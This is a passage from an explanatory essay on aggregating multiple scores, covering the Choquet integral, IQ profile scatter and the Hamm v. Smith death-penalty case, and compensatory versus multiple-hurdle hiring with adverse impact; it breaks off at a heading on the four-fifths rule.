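If every set's number is the sum of its members' numbers, the Choquet integral becomes a weighted sum. Marichal proves in *Aggregation of interacting criteria by means of the discrete Choquet integral* that it becomes an ordered weighted average if a set's number depends only on how many criteria the set contains. So it covers both families, as well as many rules that belong to neither.

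It can also give one criterion a veto and let the others compensate for each other. Grabisch and Roubens, in *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, show that a criterion has a veto when every set of criteria that leaves it out has the number 0. If literature had a veto, A's total couldn't exceed 10, whatever A's marks in science.

Mitsubishi Electric used the Choquet integral in 1991 to judge designs for a small loudspeaker on seven criteria, such as how light or precise it looked. According to Grabisch, the designers used two capacities: one close to "any", which favoured highly original designs even if they had weak points, and one close to "all", which favoured balanced designs for the average buyer. The company didn't have to decide which was correct in general, because it had two kinds of customer in mind.

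### Importance and interaction

A list of numbers for sets of criteria is hard to read, so analysts summarise it with two indices. The first, the Shapley value, measures each criterion's overall importance. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. The three subjects can be added one at a time in six possible orders, and literature's Shapley value is the average rise in the capacity when literature joins. The rise is 0.3 in the two orders where literature comes first, 0.45 in the two where it comes second, and 0.5 in the two where it comes last, so the average is about 0.417. Mathematics and physics get about 0.292 each, and the three values add up to 1.

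The interaction index measures how much more or less a pair of criteria is worth together than separately. A negative index means that the criteria overlap, and a positive one that they complement each other. For mathematics and physics without literature, the difference is 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.4. If literature is already in the set, adding one science raises the set's number by 0.6 and adding both raises it by 0.7, so the difference is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.5. The index is the average of these two differences, −0.45. For literature with either science, it is +0.10.

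By these figures, literature is the most important single subject under the new capacity, although the school's original weights put each science ahead of it. Merging mathematics and physics into one science mark would have been simpler. If the science mark is the average of the two and counts for 60%, with literature at 40%, students A, B and C get 14.2, 13.8 and 14.7. C leads again, and science as a whole still outweighs literature. Roy and Słowiński report that analysts usually prefer this kind of solution. They look for a method that handles interaction only if they can't design criteria that don't interact.

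Correlation is also a debatable reason to discount a pair of subjects. If the school wants evidence of a general talent for science, the second science mark adds little to the first. But if it wants students who know both subjects, each mark measures knowledge it wants, however strongly the marks are correlated.

Other preferences do rule out every weighted sum. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, describe a school director who judges marks from −10 to 10 in mathematics, statistics and languages. Among students who are good at mathematics, the director prefers the one who is better at languages. Among students who are bad at mathematics, the director prefers the one who is better at statistics. The four students are:

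- a (8, 6, −3)
- b (8, 5, −2)
- c (−5, 6, −3)
- d (−5, 5, −2)

The director ranks b above a, and c above d. No weighted sum can produce both rankings, because the first requires languages to have more weight than statistics and the second requires them to have less. A Choquet integral can represent both.

But if the mathematics marks change from 8 to 4 and from −5 to −1, the Choquet integral fails too, although the director's reasoning is the same. The integral's weights change only when the order of a student's marks changes. With the new marks, all four students do best in statistics, then mathematics, then languages, so the integral applies the same weights to all of them. The director cares whether the mathematics mark is above or below zero, which can't be determined from the order of the marks. Grabisch and Labreuche extend the model to cover such cases by using a number for every combination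 of good and bad criteria, but this makes it larger still.

### The cost of flexibility

A capacity on n criteria assigns a value to every subset of them. Only the values for the empty set and the full set are fixed, which leaves 2ⁿ − 2 to choose. That is 6 values for three criteria, 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty, compared with one for a power mean and n − 1 for a weighted sum.

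The usual shortcut is a two-additive capacity, which keeps an importance for each criterion and an interaction for each pair, and ignores any further interaction among three or more. The Choquet integral then has a much simpler form. Write φᵢ for the Shapley value of criterion i and Iᵢⱼ for the interaction index of criteria i and j:

total = (sum of φᵢsᵢ over all criteria) − ½ × (sum of Iᵢⱼ × |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all pairs)

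The first part is a weighted sum. The second part lowers the total when two complementary criteria have very different scores, and raises it when two overlapping criteria do. Ten criteria need ten importances, which must add up to 1, and 45 interactions, for a total of 55 numbers. Grabisch and Labreuche call this probably the best compromise between simplicity and richness. For the three students, the formula gives 13.8, 13.7 and 14.9 with the importances and interactions computed above, all within 0.1 of the full calculation.

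Grouping the criteria also reduces how many numbers are needed. Researchers who studied the quality of colour prints in 1988 had 15 criteria, which would have required 32,766 numbers. Grabisch reports that they sorted the criteria into three groups and used one Choquet integral within each group and another across the groups. With five criteria in each group, this would take 96 numbers.

An analyst could get a capacity's numbers by asking people directly about imaginary options that are perfect on some criteria and unacceptable on the rest, but Grabisch and Labreuche note that people may not feel comfortable comparing options that don't correspond to anything real. The analyst could instead collect judgments about realistic cases and search for a capacity that reproduces them. If the judge can give each case an overall score, a computer can look for a capacity that minimises the squared differences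 between those scores and the model's scores. If the judge can only say which of two cases is better, each answer becomes a constraint that the capacity must satisfy. The judge may also add statements such as "literature matters more than physics" or "these two criteria overlap". Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer (2007) review the main methods and provide them in a free software package called Kappalab.

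A few judgments rarely single out one rule. The ranking of C above A above B fits Grabisch's capacity, but it also fits a weighted sum with 60% for science, and many other rules. Grabisch and Roubens found that when data are scarce, minimising squared error can produce counterintuitive capacities with many values close to 0 or 1. Some methods therefore start from the ordinary average and depart from it only as far as the judgments require. For the three students, a small departure would be enough, because A and C already tie at 14.67 on the ordinary average. Starting from the average is a sensible default, but a judge given a complicated capacity should ask how much of it came from the judgments and how much from the method.

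### Uses in evaluating AI

Simple power means are common in AI evaluation. The F1 score, a standard measure for classifiers, is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that were correct and the share of correct items that were flagged. *CrypFormBench* (2026), a test of how well language models analyse cryptographic schemes, uses harmonic means to penalise imbalance between two scores, one for producing output that an analysis tool can process and one for getting the right answer. A model with 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second gets 0.45, where an ordinary average would give 0.6. Fourati's proposal applies power means to much broader profiles.

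Papers from 2025 and 2026 that rank AI models by ordered weighted averages or Choquet integrals are hard to find. The closest may be *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026), which ranks models that turn text into lists of numbers. It uses several methods from decision analysis, including the weighted sum and a method that ranks models higher if they are close to an ideal profile and far from the worst one.

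Some AI systems use the Choquet integral internally. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes a neural network whose layers are Choquet integrals, which learn to merge redundant concepts. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) uses the integral to combine evidence from language models about whether one event caused another. Neither uses it to compare models. A network can learn the integral's capacity from many training examples, but someone ranking models on ten abilities would need 1,022 numbers, or at least 55, and has no agreed set of correct overall scores to fit them to.

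Another obstacle is that scores on different tests may not be comparable. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that rescaling a legal score and a quantitative score to run from zero to one doesn't show that a gain of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement on both. This is already a problem for a weighted sum. Ordered weighted averages and Choquet integrals also sort the scores, so they require a 60 on one test to be better than a 55 on another.

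In the earlier example, weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 put Y ahead of Z by 60 to 58.5. If the examiners had given everybody ten more points on the second test, Z would have beaten Y by 64.5 to 61. A weighted sum would have kept the original order, because each candidate's total would have risen by the same amount. AI benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, and nobody has set them so that equal scores mean equal ability. A model's lowest score may therefore reflect its weakest ability or only the hardest benchmark. Any rule that leans towards "all" puts extra weight on that score, so the soundness of its result depends heavily on which explanation is true.

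## Should one IQ score be reported when abilities are uneven?

Intelligence tests have a common scale, unlike AI benchmarks, because their publishers compare every score with those of a large sample of people. A psychologist can therefore tell whether someone is better at one kind of problem than at another. Most studies that tested whether to set the total score aside when the part scores differ widely found that the total works about as well for people with uneven scores as for people with even ones. Many psychologists were nevertheless trained to set it aside.

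### From subtests to a total

A Wechsler test consists of short subtests, such as defining words, copying patterns with blocks or repeating strings of digits. On the WAIS-IV, the adult version from 2008, the examiner converts each subtest result into a score with an average of 10 for the person's age group. The examiner uses ten of these scores to calculate four index scores, with three subtests each for verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning and two each for working memory and processing speed. The full-scale IQ comes from the sum of all ten subtest scores. The index scores and the full-scale IQ each have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

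The total is compensatory, since a good vocabulary can make up for slow work. Suppose someone has index scores of 125, 110, 95 and 85, in the order just given. Their average, weighted by number of subtests, is 106.5. The full-scale IQ would be higher, about 108 if every pair of indexes correlates at 0.5, because few people average that far above 100. Low scores also combine into a more extreme total. Someone with 70 on all four indexes would get a total in the low 60s, because scoring that low on all four is rarer than scoring that low on any one.

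### The 23-point rule

The first person above has a 40-point gap between the highest and lowest index, a spread that psychologists call scatter. Slaughter (2023) reports in *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ* that clinicians in the 1930s and 1940s took scatter as a sign of mental illness because they assumed that healthy people had flat profiles. Research had undermined this idea by the early 1950s. In 1979 the psychologist Alan Kaufman gave profile reading a new purpose, which was to find strengths and weaknesses that could help diagnose and treat learning problems.

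Kaufman and three co-authors set a threshold in a 2005 guidebook to the KABC-II, a children's test that he had helped write. They advised examiners to interpret the index scores instead of the total if the highest and lowest differ by 23 points or more, which is one and a half standard deviations (22.5 points) rounded up. The manuals for the WAIS-IV and for the 2014 children's test, the WISC-V, give similar advice with thresholds of roughly 15 to 20 points. None of these books gave evidence that the total becomes less valid at its threshold.

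Most normal children also meet the threshold. McGill (2016), in *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score*, used the KABC-II's norming sample, 2,025 people aged 7 to 18 whom the publisher had chosen to represent the American population. Of these, 1,209 (59.7%, usually quoted as 59%) had a gap of at least 23 points.

The figure is about what ordinary variation would produce. If five index scores are normally distributed and every pair correlates at 0.5, about 54% of people will have a gap of 23 points or more. With correlations of 0.4, about 63% will. Under a stricter definition of "flat", even fewer people have a reportable total. In *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles*, Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2002) counted a profile as variable if any two of its four indexes differed by a statistically significant amount, and 81% of their 873 children had such a profile.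 A rule that discards the total for most people should rest on strong evidence that something is wrong with the total.

### Does the total stop working?

Fiorello and colleagues offered the best-known evidence. They took children from the norming sample of an earlier Wechsler test, excluded those with a full-scale IQ below 80 or above 120, and split the rest into 707 with variable profiles and 166 with flat ones. The two groups had almost the same average IQ, just over 100. The researchers then used commonality analysis to divide the variation in full-scale IQ into portions that only one of the four indexes explained and portions that several indexes shared.

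| Share of the variation in full-scale IQ | Flat profiles | Variable profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to one index | 9% | 61% |
| Shared by two or more indexes | 89% | 36% |
| Shared by all four (part of the row above) | 64% | 2% |

The results for two small clinical groups were closer to those for the variable children. The unique share of the variation was 58% among 47 children with learning disabilities and 47% among 51 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The researchers concluded that the total may not adequately represent general intellectual functioning for about four-fifths of typical children. Slaughter reports that a 2007 paper by Fiorello and others repeated the result with a sample of children with disabilities.

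Several psychologists replied that the method couldn't support the conclusion. Dice illustrate the main problem. If you roll two dice many times and separate the doubles from the other rolls, the dice correlate perfectly among the doubles and slightly negatively, at −0.2, among the others. Yet the dice don't influence each other, and their sum counts the spots equally accurately in both groups. Sorting children by whether their index scores agree similarly guarantees a lot of shared variation in the flat group and little in the other, whatever the total measures. Leaving out children with very high or low totals reduces the shared variation further, because those children differ most from the others in overall level.

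The analysis also predicted the total score from the index scores used to calculate it. This showed how the indexes overlapped in each group, but the analysis didn't check whether the total predicted anything outside the IQ test.

Watkins, Glutting and Lei tested that directly in *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability* (2007). They used three samples: 412 and 136 participants from studies that had linked Wechsler tests to achievement tests, and 460 students in special education. In each sample they matched people with and without significant scatter on full-scale IQ, age, gender and ethnicity, and in the special education sample also on type of disability. If scatter makes full-scale IQ less valid, it should predict reading and mathematics less well in the scattered group. Full-scale IQ predicted both in every sample. Neither scatter nor its interaction with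 IQ (a check for whether IQ predicts differently as scatter grows) improved the prediction by a statistically significant amount. A small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 136, but the two larger samples also showed no sign of the large loss of predictive power that the 23-point rule assumes.

McGill then analysed the 1,209 scattered profiles on the KABC-II. The five abilities the test is meant to measure still appeared as separate factors. A general factor above them still accounted for about 30% of all the variation in subtest scores, while no single ability accounted for more than about 9%. The total score strongly predicted achievement, and adding the index scores generally improved the predictions by a trivial amount. The largest improvement came from the index for acquired knowledge, which explained about another 9% of the variation in reading among 13- to 18-year-olds.

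These were children from the general population, but clinicians mostly see people with suspected problems. Slaughter therefore studied 1,211 people, mostly of college age, who had taken the WAIS-IV at a university clinic after a referral. Significant scatter was present in 616 of them and absent in 595. In the scattered group, the general factor again accounted for more variation than any other, and the full-scale IQ had large effects in predicting achievement. The four specific factors together produced a statistically significant improvement in the predictions, but each added little individually. Selecting people for scatter weakens the correlations between their indexes, which makes a general factor harder to find. McGill and Slaughter both found one anyway, which is fairly strong evidence against the rule.

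Fiorello and colleagues have a good objection to how this research tests whether the indexes add anything to the total. Studies of this kind usually enter the total first and then measure how much more the indexes explain. But the total and the indexes come from largely the same subtests, so whichever is entered first is credited with what both could explain. When some of the same researchers entered the indexes first in 2001, the total added little. The order of entry therefore can't show whether the total or the profile is more real. The objection applies to the claim that indexes add almost nothing, but not to the separate finding that the total predicts achievement well in people with scatter.

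### Why an uneven profile doesn't spoil the total

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This positive correlation is one reason a total can be informative even about somebody whose scores differ a lot. In a simplified model, each of a person's k index scores has two parts:

sᵢ = 100 + G + eᵢ

Suppose a person's score on index i is 100 + G + eᵢ, where G is common to all the indexes and eᵢ is specific to index i (including measurement error). The average of the indexes is then 100 + G + ē, where ē is the average of the eᵢ. The average is therefore off by ē as an estimate of the common part, 100 + G.

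The gap between two indexes is eᵢ − eⱼ, the difference between their specific parts, because G cancels out. If the specific parts are normally distributed, independent and equally variable, the gaps between them give no information about their average. A person with a 40-point gap is then no more likely to have a misleading total than a person with a 5-point gap. The first person's high and low specific parts may largely cancel, while the second person's may all be high, and an examiner could not tell this from the profile.

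How well the average reflects G depends instead on r, the correlation between indexes across the whole population. The correlation between the average and G is

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If four indexes measure one common ability equally well and correlate with each other at r = 0.5, their average correlates at about 0.89 with that ability, compared with 0.71 for one index alone. With r = 0.1, the average's correlation drops to about 0.55, and with r = 0 there is no common ability to estimate. The argument for reporting one score therefore applies to AI systems only if their scores correlate in the same way.

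Some uneven profiles may mislead a little because real indexes don't contribute equally to the common part, contrary to the model's assumption. Still, the model explains why Watkins and colleagues could match people on their totals and find no difference between even and uneven profiles. It also explains the flaw in the argument for the 23-point rule. A total of 108 can be a good estimate of what scores of 125, 110, 95 and 85 have in common, even though it looks like a poor summary because it is far from three of them.

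### What a profile is for

Intelligence tests have purposes besides predicting school grades. Defenders of profile reading say the goal of an assessment is to work out what causes a person's learning problem and what would help. The speed score of 85 might give a tutor reason to offer extra time, but the total of 108 does not. Fiorello and colleagues also cite a brain-scan study in which children with an unusually small left planum temporale, an area associated with understanding language, scored more than 15 points higher on perceptual tasks than on verbal ones. Such a gap may reflect a real difference in ability that is not visible in the total.

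This is a good reason to report the indexes, but it doesn't show that psychologists can use them to choose a treatment. Slaughter's literature review describes a 2016 meta-analysis that found mostly small effects for academic interventions based on cognitive scores. Other studies found that methods based on patterns of strengths and weaknesses were poor at identifying learning disabilities. One reason may be that these patterns are too common to distinguish people with a disorder from those without one. In a 1997 study, about 62% of people had at least one significant strength or weakness among their index scores.

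Practice has not followed this research closely. In a 2000 survey of 354 school psychologists, 89% interpreted index scores, subtest scores or both. In another survey from 2019, more than half routinely used some form of profile analysis. The evidence supports reporting the total score even when scatter is large, with the index scores alongside it as a description. Basing a diagnosis or treatment on the shape of the profile requires separate evidence.

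### Five IQ scores from one man

Joseph Smith, a prisoner on death row in Alabama, took five IQ tests over several decades and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) concerned how to combine these scores. Combining them differs from adding up the parts of a single test, where a high vocabulary score can make up for a low speed score. The five totals are repeated attempts to measure the same thing, so a high score is evidence that a low one may have been wrong.

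The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disability, and left the states to work out the details. Alabama uses a conjunctive rule, under which a prisoner must prove an IQ of 70 or below, significant problems in everyday functioning, and that both were present before age 18. All of Smith's scores were above 70, but the Court had ruled in 2014 and 2017 that judges must take into account an IQ score's standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of its error. The standard error for Smith's score of 72 was 3 points, so the usual range ran from 69 to 75.

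In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for Smith because the error range of his lowest score extended down to 69. This is a disjunctive rule, since one low enough score is sufficient whatever the others are. Alabama listed alternatives including the median, the highest score and the overlap of the error ranges.

Another option is a composite, which treats the tests as parts of one larger test and, like a Wechsler total, falls further from the mean than a simple average of the scores would. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Alabama, illustrated this with two composites calculated by its lawyer. It could not find published correlations between Smith's older and newer tests, so it combined the three older scores separately from the two newer ones.

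| Rule | Result for Smith | Does it reach 70? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of any score's error range | 72 − 3 = 69 | Yes |
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Median | 74 | No |
| Plain average | 74.6 | No |
| Overlap of 95% ranges | 72 to 78 at most | No |
| Composite, three older tests | 73.3 (95% range 70 to 77) | Only at the edge of the range |
| Composite, two newer tests | 75.7 (95% range 72 to 79) | No |
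| Holistic judgment | No single number | The trial judge decided that Smith met the criterion |

The overlap in the table uses the three tests whose standard errors or ranges appear in the opinions; the other two could only narrow it. The composites are slightly below the plain averages of 73.7 and 76 because several very low scores are rarer than one. The Foundation calculated that the chance of Smith's true IQ rounding to 70 or below was about 6% based on the older tests and 0.1% based on the newer ones.

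The lowest-score and highest-score rules both become less reliable as a person takes more tests. Suppose someone's true IQ is 76, each test has a standard error of 3, and the errors are independent. The chance that the lower end of the range reaches 70 is about 16% on one test, and about 58% on at least one of five. The highest-score rule errs in the opposite direction. Someone with a true IQ of 68 has about a 25% chance of scoring above 70 on one test, and about a 77% chance of doing so at least once in five. The median doesn't drift up or down as tests are added. Under a median rule, someone in Smith's position would qualify only if at least three of the five scores were 70 or below.

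The American Psychological Association (2025) and two other professional bodies, writing in support of Smith, told the Court that taking the highest score and plain averaging were both unsound. They accepted several other ways of combining scores, but only as part of a wider assessment that includes how the person copes with everyday life. They argued that more tests reduce the error but don't remove it.

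### A dismissal without a ruling

In 2024, the Supreme Court asked the appeals court to clarify its reasoning. The appeals court no longer defended the one-low-score rule, and answered that it had judged the scores holistically, in the context of expert testimony. The case then returned to the Supreme Court, which dismissed it on May 21, 2026, without deciding how courts should combine scores. The Supreme Court did not announce a vote, but four justices dissented, so The New Republic infers that the other five supported the dismissal.

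Justice Alito, in the main dissent, would have approved three methods: a composite, the median where the error ranges overlap, and an expert's judgment about where the scores cluster. He called the one-low-score approach "flagrantly unsound". He argued that a value at the end of an error range is less likely than one in the middle, and that anxiety, tiredness or lack of effort can lower a score while nothing similar raises it. He imagined a pupil with five scores of 100, five in the 90s, one in the 80s and a single 71. Under that approach, a court could not reject this pupil's claim on IQ alone. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch joined the part of the dissent setting out the three methods, but only Justice Thomas joined the part attacking the lower courts' analysis.

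Justice Sotomayor, with Justice Jackson, replied that this was the wrong case for choosing a method. All the parties agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single formula, and none of the experts at trial had calculated a median or a composite. She also disputed that the higher scores are more accurate. Disability specialists had told the Court that when several scores lie far below 100, the true score is likely to be even further below 100. Repeated tests may also share a flaw, in which case their agreement proves little.

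Alito is right on the narrow statistical point. A rule that uses only the lowest score discards the information in the other four, and the example of the pupil shows how wrong the result can be. But his preferred methods estimate only one of Alabama's three criteria, and they can't settle how much weight a court should give to other evidence when the estimate is a few points from the cutoff. Sotomayor's holistic approach can use that evidence, but two careful judges could apply it to the same file and disagree, and Smith's own lawyer could not say how high a set of scores would have to be to end the inquiry.

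The trial shows how much can depend on the expert. Alabama's psychologist gave Smith a score of 74 but argued that this understated his ability, partly because his subtest scores were uneven, which the psychologist thought pointed to a learning disability. Smith's experts concluded from the same five scores, together with his schooling and daily life, that he was intellectually disabled. The trial judge called it a close case and sided with Smith's experts. The dismissal left that decision in place and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026), effectively spared Smith from execution.

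## Do hiring cutoffs select better people than a total score?

Like the courts in *Hamm v. Smith*, employers combine several imperfect scores, but employers can later check how well the people they chose do the job. Simulations based on such data suggest that a total score usually selects slightly better performers than a series of cutoffs does. Cutoffs can still be the better choice, because testing in stages is cheaper and some jobs require a particular ability.

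### Three designs

An employer with several tests can use them in three main ways:

- **Composite:** every applicant takes every test, and the employer adds up the weighted scores and hires from the top down.
- **Simultaneous cutoffs:** every applicant takes every test and must reach the cutoff on each one.
- **Multiple-hurdle selection:** applicants take the tests in stages, and only those who pass one stage go on to the next.

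The composite is compensatory, while simultaneous cutoffs and hurdles are conjunctive. With the same cutoffs, the two conjunctive designs pass the same people, but hurdles cost less because testing stops at an applicant's first failure. In *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection*, De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006) say that giving every test to every applicant is clearly best for accuracy, but that cost and logistics often make it impractical. Employers therefore tend to put cheap tests first and keep expensive ones, such as interviews, for the applicants who remain.

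Cutoffs are somewhat less accurate than a total score, even when everyone takes every test. Suppose two uncorrelated tests each correlate at 0.35 with job performance, and the employer wants to hire 20% of applicants. If the employer hires those with the highest total scores, they will perform on average 0.69 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If the employer instead sets the same cutoff on both tests, so that 20% of applicants pass both, those hired will perform 0.62 standard deviations better. The cutoffs reject people who are excellent on one test but just below the cutoff on the other, and replace them with people just above the cutoff on both.

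### How well a composite predicts performance

A test's validity, in this context, is its correlation with later job performance. If each test's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the validity of a composite is

(w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / √(sum of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over all i and j)

where wᵢ is the weight of test i, rᵢ is its validity and rᵢⱼ is its correlation with test j (1 when i and j are the same test). The top of the fraction grows when tests predict performance, and the bottom grows when they overlap. A new test therefore helps most if it predicts performance without repeating what the other tests measure.

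personnelSelectionUtility's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, the guide to a software package, has an example with four measures. Their validities are illustrative but similar to published ones: 0.37 for a test of cognitive ability, 0.35 for a structured interview, 0.16 for conscientiousness and 0.23 for biodata (questions about a person's background and experience). With equal weights, the formula gives 1.11 / √7.02 = 0.419, which is better than any of the four alone. The top 20% of applicants score 1.40 standard deviations above average on this composite, so their expected performance is 1.40 × 0.419 = 0.586 standard deviations above average.

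Adding a second test doesn't always improve hiring. If a test with a validity of 0.5 and an uncorrelated one with a validity of 0.1 get equal weight, the composite's validity is only 0.42, so the employer would do better to drop the second test. Regression weights, which an analyst chooses to make the composite predict performance as well as possible, would raise the validity to 0.51. Most research on whether a second test is worth adding assumes regression weights, but *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) shows that with equal weights or hurdles, a second test can add nothing or even make predictions worse than the first test alone.

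### When testing in stages pays off

Ock and Oswald (2018), in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, simulated hiring with composites and with multiple hurdles. Composites selected people with higher expected performance. In most conditions they also had higher utility, which is the money value of better performance minus the cost of testing.

The software guide builds on this design. An employer hires 100 of 500 applicants and values one standard deviation of performance at $60,000 per hire. Under the composite, all 500 take all four measures, at $1,000 per applicant. Under the hurdles, all 500 take the three cheaper measures, at $100 per applicant. The employer then interviews the 125 with the highest equally weighted sum of those measures, at $900 per applicant, and hires the 100 who do best in the interview.

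| | Composite | Hurdles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (standard deviations above average) | 0.586 | 0.570 |
| Value of that performance | $3,519,000 | $3,418,000 |
| Cost of testing | $500,000 | $162,500 |
| Net utility | $3,019,000 | $3,256,000 |

The composite's hires are worth about $100,000 more, but the hurdles save $337,500 in testing, so the hurdles come out about $237,000 ahead.

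This result is sensitive to simulation error. The 0.570 is the average of 1,000 simulated hires, and an average of that many is typically off by about 0.03, which is worth about $180,000 here. Calculating it directly from the normal distribution gives about 0.54, which reduces the hurdles' lead to about $60,000. The composite would then come out ahead if a standard deviation of performance were worth more than about $73,000.

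The weights matter too. Regression weights would raise the composite's expected performance to about 0.65 and put it about $300,000 ahead of the equally weighted hurdles. But if the first hurdle also used regression weights, the hurdles would regain a lead of about $55,000. A fair comparison has to choose the weights equally well in both designs. A later table in the guide varies the interview's cost and the value of performance. It uses new random draws and doesn't set equal weights for the composite. With the original costs and value, the composite is $429,000 ahead, although the hurdles win in six of the table's nine cases.

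With equally good weights, the composite's advantage in this example is about 0.05 standard deviations per hire. That is worth paying for if tests are cheap or good performance is very valuable, but an employer with thousands of applicants and an expensive interview will usually do better by screening first.

### Why equal weights often do nearly as well

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the statistician Howard Wainer argued that equal weights often predict about as well as weights fitted to data. One reason is that changing the weights on positively correlated tests usually has little effect on the ranking. In the four-measure example, the regression weights are about 0.28 for cognitive ability, 0.24 for the interview, 0.10 for conscientiousness and 0.04 for biodata, but the composite they produce correlates at 0.91 with the equally weighted one. The regression-weighted composite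 has a validity of 0.46, compared with 0.42 for the equally weighted one.

The other reason is that an employer has to estimate the best weights from limited data. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns that won't recur among new applicants. If the employer fitted the four weights to the records of 50 people, the validity of those weights for new applicants would average about 0.41, slightly lower than the validity of equal weights. With 500 people, it would average about 0.46.

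Equal weights work well only if the scores are on comparable scales and every test is reasonably useful, as the pair of tests with validities of 0.5 and 0.1 shows. personnelSelectionUtility calls equal weights a reasonable default when the tests' validities are similar or uncertain.

### Measurement error under "all" and "any"

Every test result depends partly on luck, and the rule for combining results determines which mistakes that luck produces. Suppose five tests all measure whether a person is qualified. A qualified person passes each with probability 0.9, an unqualified person passes each with probability 0.1, and the errors are independent.

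| Rule | Qualified people who pass | Unqualified people who pass |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 59% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| At least one test | 99.999% | 41% |

As the number of tests grows, so does the risk that at least one result is misleading, as with Joseph Smith's IQ scores. The conjunctive rule therefore fails more qualified people, and the disjunctive rule passes more unqualified ones. With the counting rule in the middle row or a cutoff on the average score, a few mistakes in either direction can cancel out.

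How much these errors matter depends on who applies. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, the "any" rule passes all 100 along with about 369 unqualified people, so nearly four-fifths of those who pass are unqualified. The "all" rule passes 59 qualified people and almost nobody else. That might be enough for an employer with 50 vacancies, but it rejects 41 qualified people. Allowing one retake of each failed test would raise the qualified pass rate to 95% and still keep out almost all unqualified people, as long as the errors on the retake were also independent.

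Real errors are rarely independent. Someone who is ill on the day of testing may do badly on all five tests. Such shared errors make the "all" rule less harsh than it appears in the table, but they also make the counting rule less reliable. The example also assumes that the five tests measure the same thing. If they measured five abilities the job requires, passing someone with only three of them would be a mistake.

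Schools face the same choice when they select pupils for gifted programmes, which offer extra teaching to unusually able children. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014) compared how "and", "or" and "mean" rules affect the number of pupils identified, the spread of ability among them and the accuracy of the selection.

The choice of rule can greatly change how many pupils a school admits. If 10% of pupils reach the cutoff on each of two tests, and scores on the two are unrelated, the school admits 1% of pupils under the "and" rule, 19% under the "or" rule, and 3.5% if it applies the same cutoff to the average of the two scores. These differences shrink as the correlation between the tests rises. A school that switches from "and" to "or" without changing its cutoffs will admit more pupils as well as different ones, and it needs to separate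 these two effects to know which rule is more accurate.

McBee and colleagues also simulated the complicated mix of criteria that the state of Georgia requires. In a conference abstract, McBee, Pan and Peters reported that a scheme based on Georgia's law may perform poorly and that they had found better alternatives.

### Adverse impact

A hiring procedure has adverse impact if it selects people from one group, such as a race or sex, at a much lower rate than people from another. The usual American test is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's hiring rate indicates adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006, *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*). If an employer hires 5 of 9 applicants from one group and 3 of 9 from another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6, below the threshold of 0.8.

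Moderate differences in average scores produce low ratios when an employer is selective. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, calculate that if two groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart and the employer hires 25% of the higher-scoring group, it will hire about 12% of the other, a ratio of 0.48. Small numbers can also produce a low ratio by chance. If an employer hires 30 of 300 applicants, and 60 of the applicants belong to a minority group with the same average score as the majority, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 24% of the time.

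Sackett and colleagues also compared several ways of using the same four kinds of measure to hire a quarter of an applicant pool that was 80% white and 20% Black. They took the validities and group differences from earlier published research. The two-stage designs below keep half the applicants at each stage and weight the measures equally.

| Design | Average performance of those hired | Ratio of hiring rates |
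|---|---|---|
| One composite, regression weights | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| One composite, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Interview and conscientiousness, then cognitive ability and biodata | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Cognitive ability and biodata, then interview and conscientiousness | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Conscientiousness only | 0.28 | 0.93 |

The composite again outperforms the hurdles by about 0.05 when both use equal weights. Only the conscientiousness test meets the four-fifths standard, but with much lower performance. Reversing the order of the stages raises the ratio from 0.39 to 0.45 with hardly any loss in performance, even though the tests with the largest differences between groups then come first.

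That order may not work best elsewhere. Sackett and Roth (1996), in *Multi-stage selection strategies*, simulated 14 ways of using two tests with different score gaps between groups. They found that the results depended on how many applicants the employer kept at each stage, and that the best choice depended on how much the employer valued performance relative to minority hiring. They concluded that there was no simple rule for choosing which kind of hurdle to use.

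Adding a test on which the groups score equally reduces the overall group difference less than people tend to expect. If the groups differ by one standard deviation on the first test and the two tests are uncorrelated, they differ by 0.71 standard deviations on an equally weighted composite, not 0.5. Choosing the weights deliberately can do more. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, describe a method that finds the weights with the least adverse impact for each level of expected performance. An employer can then see how much minority hiring would rise if it gave up 1% or 5% of expected performance.

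### The four-fifths rule in American law

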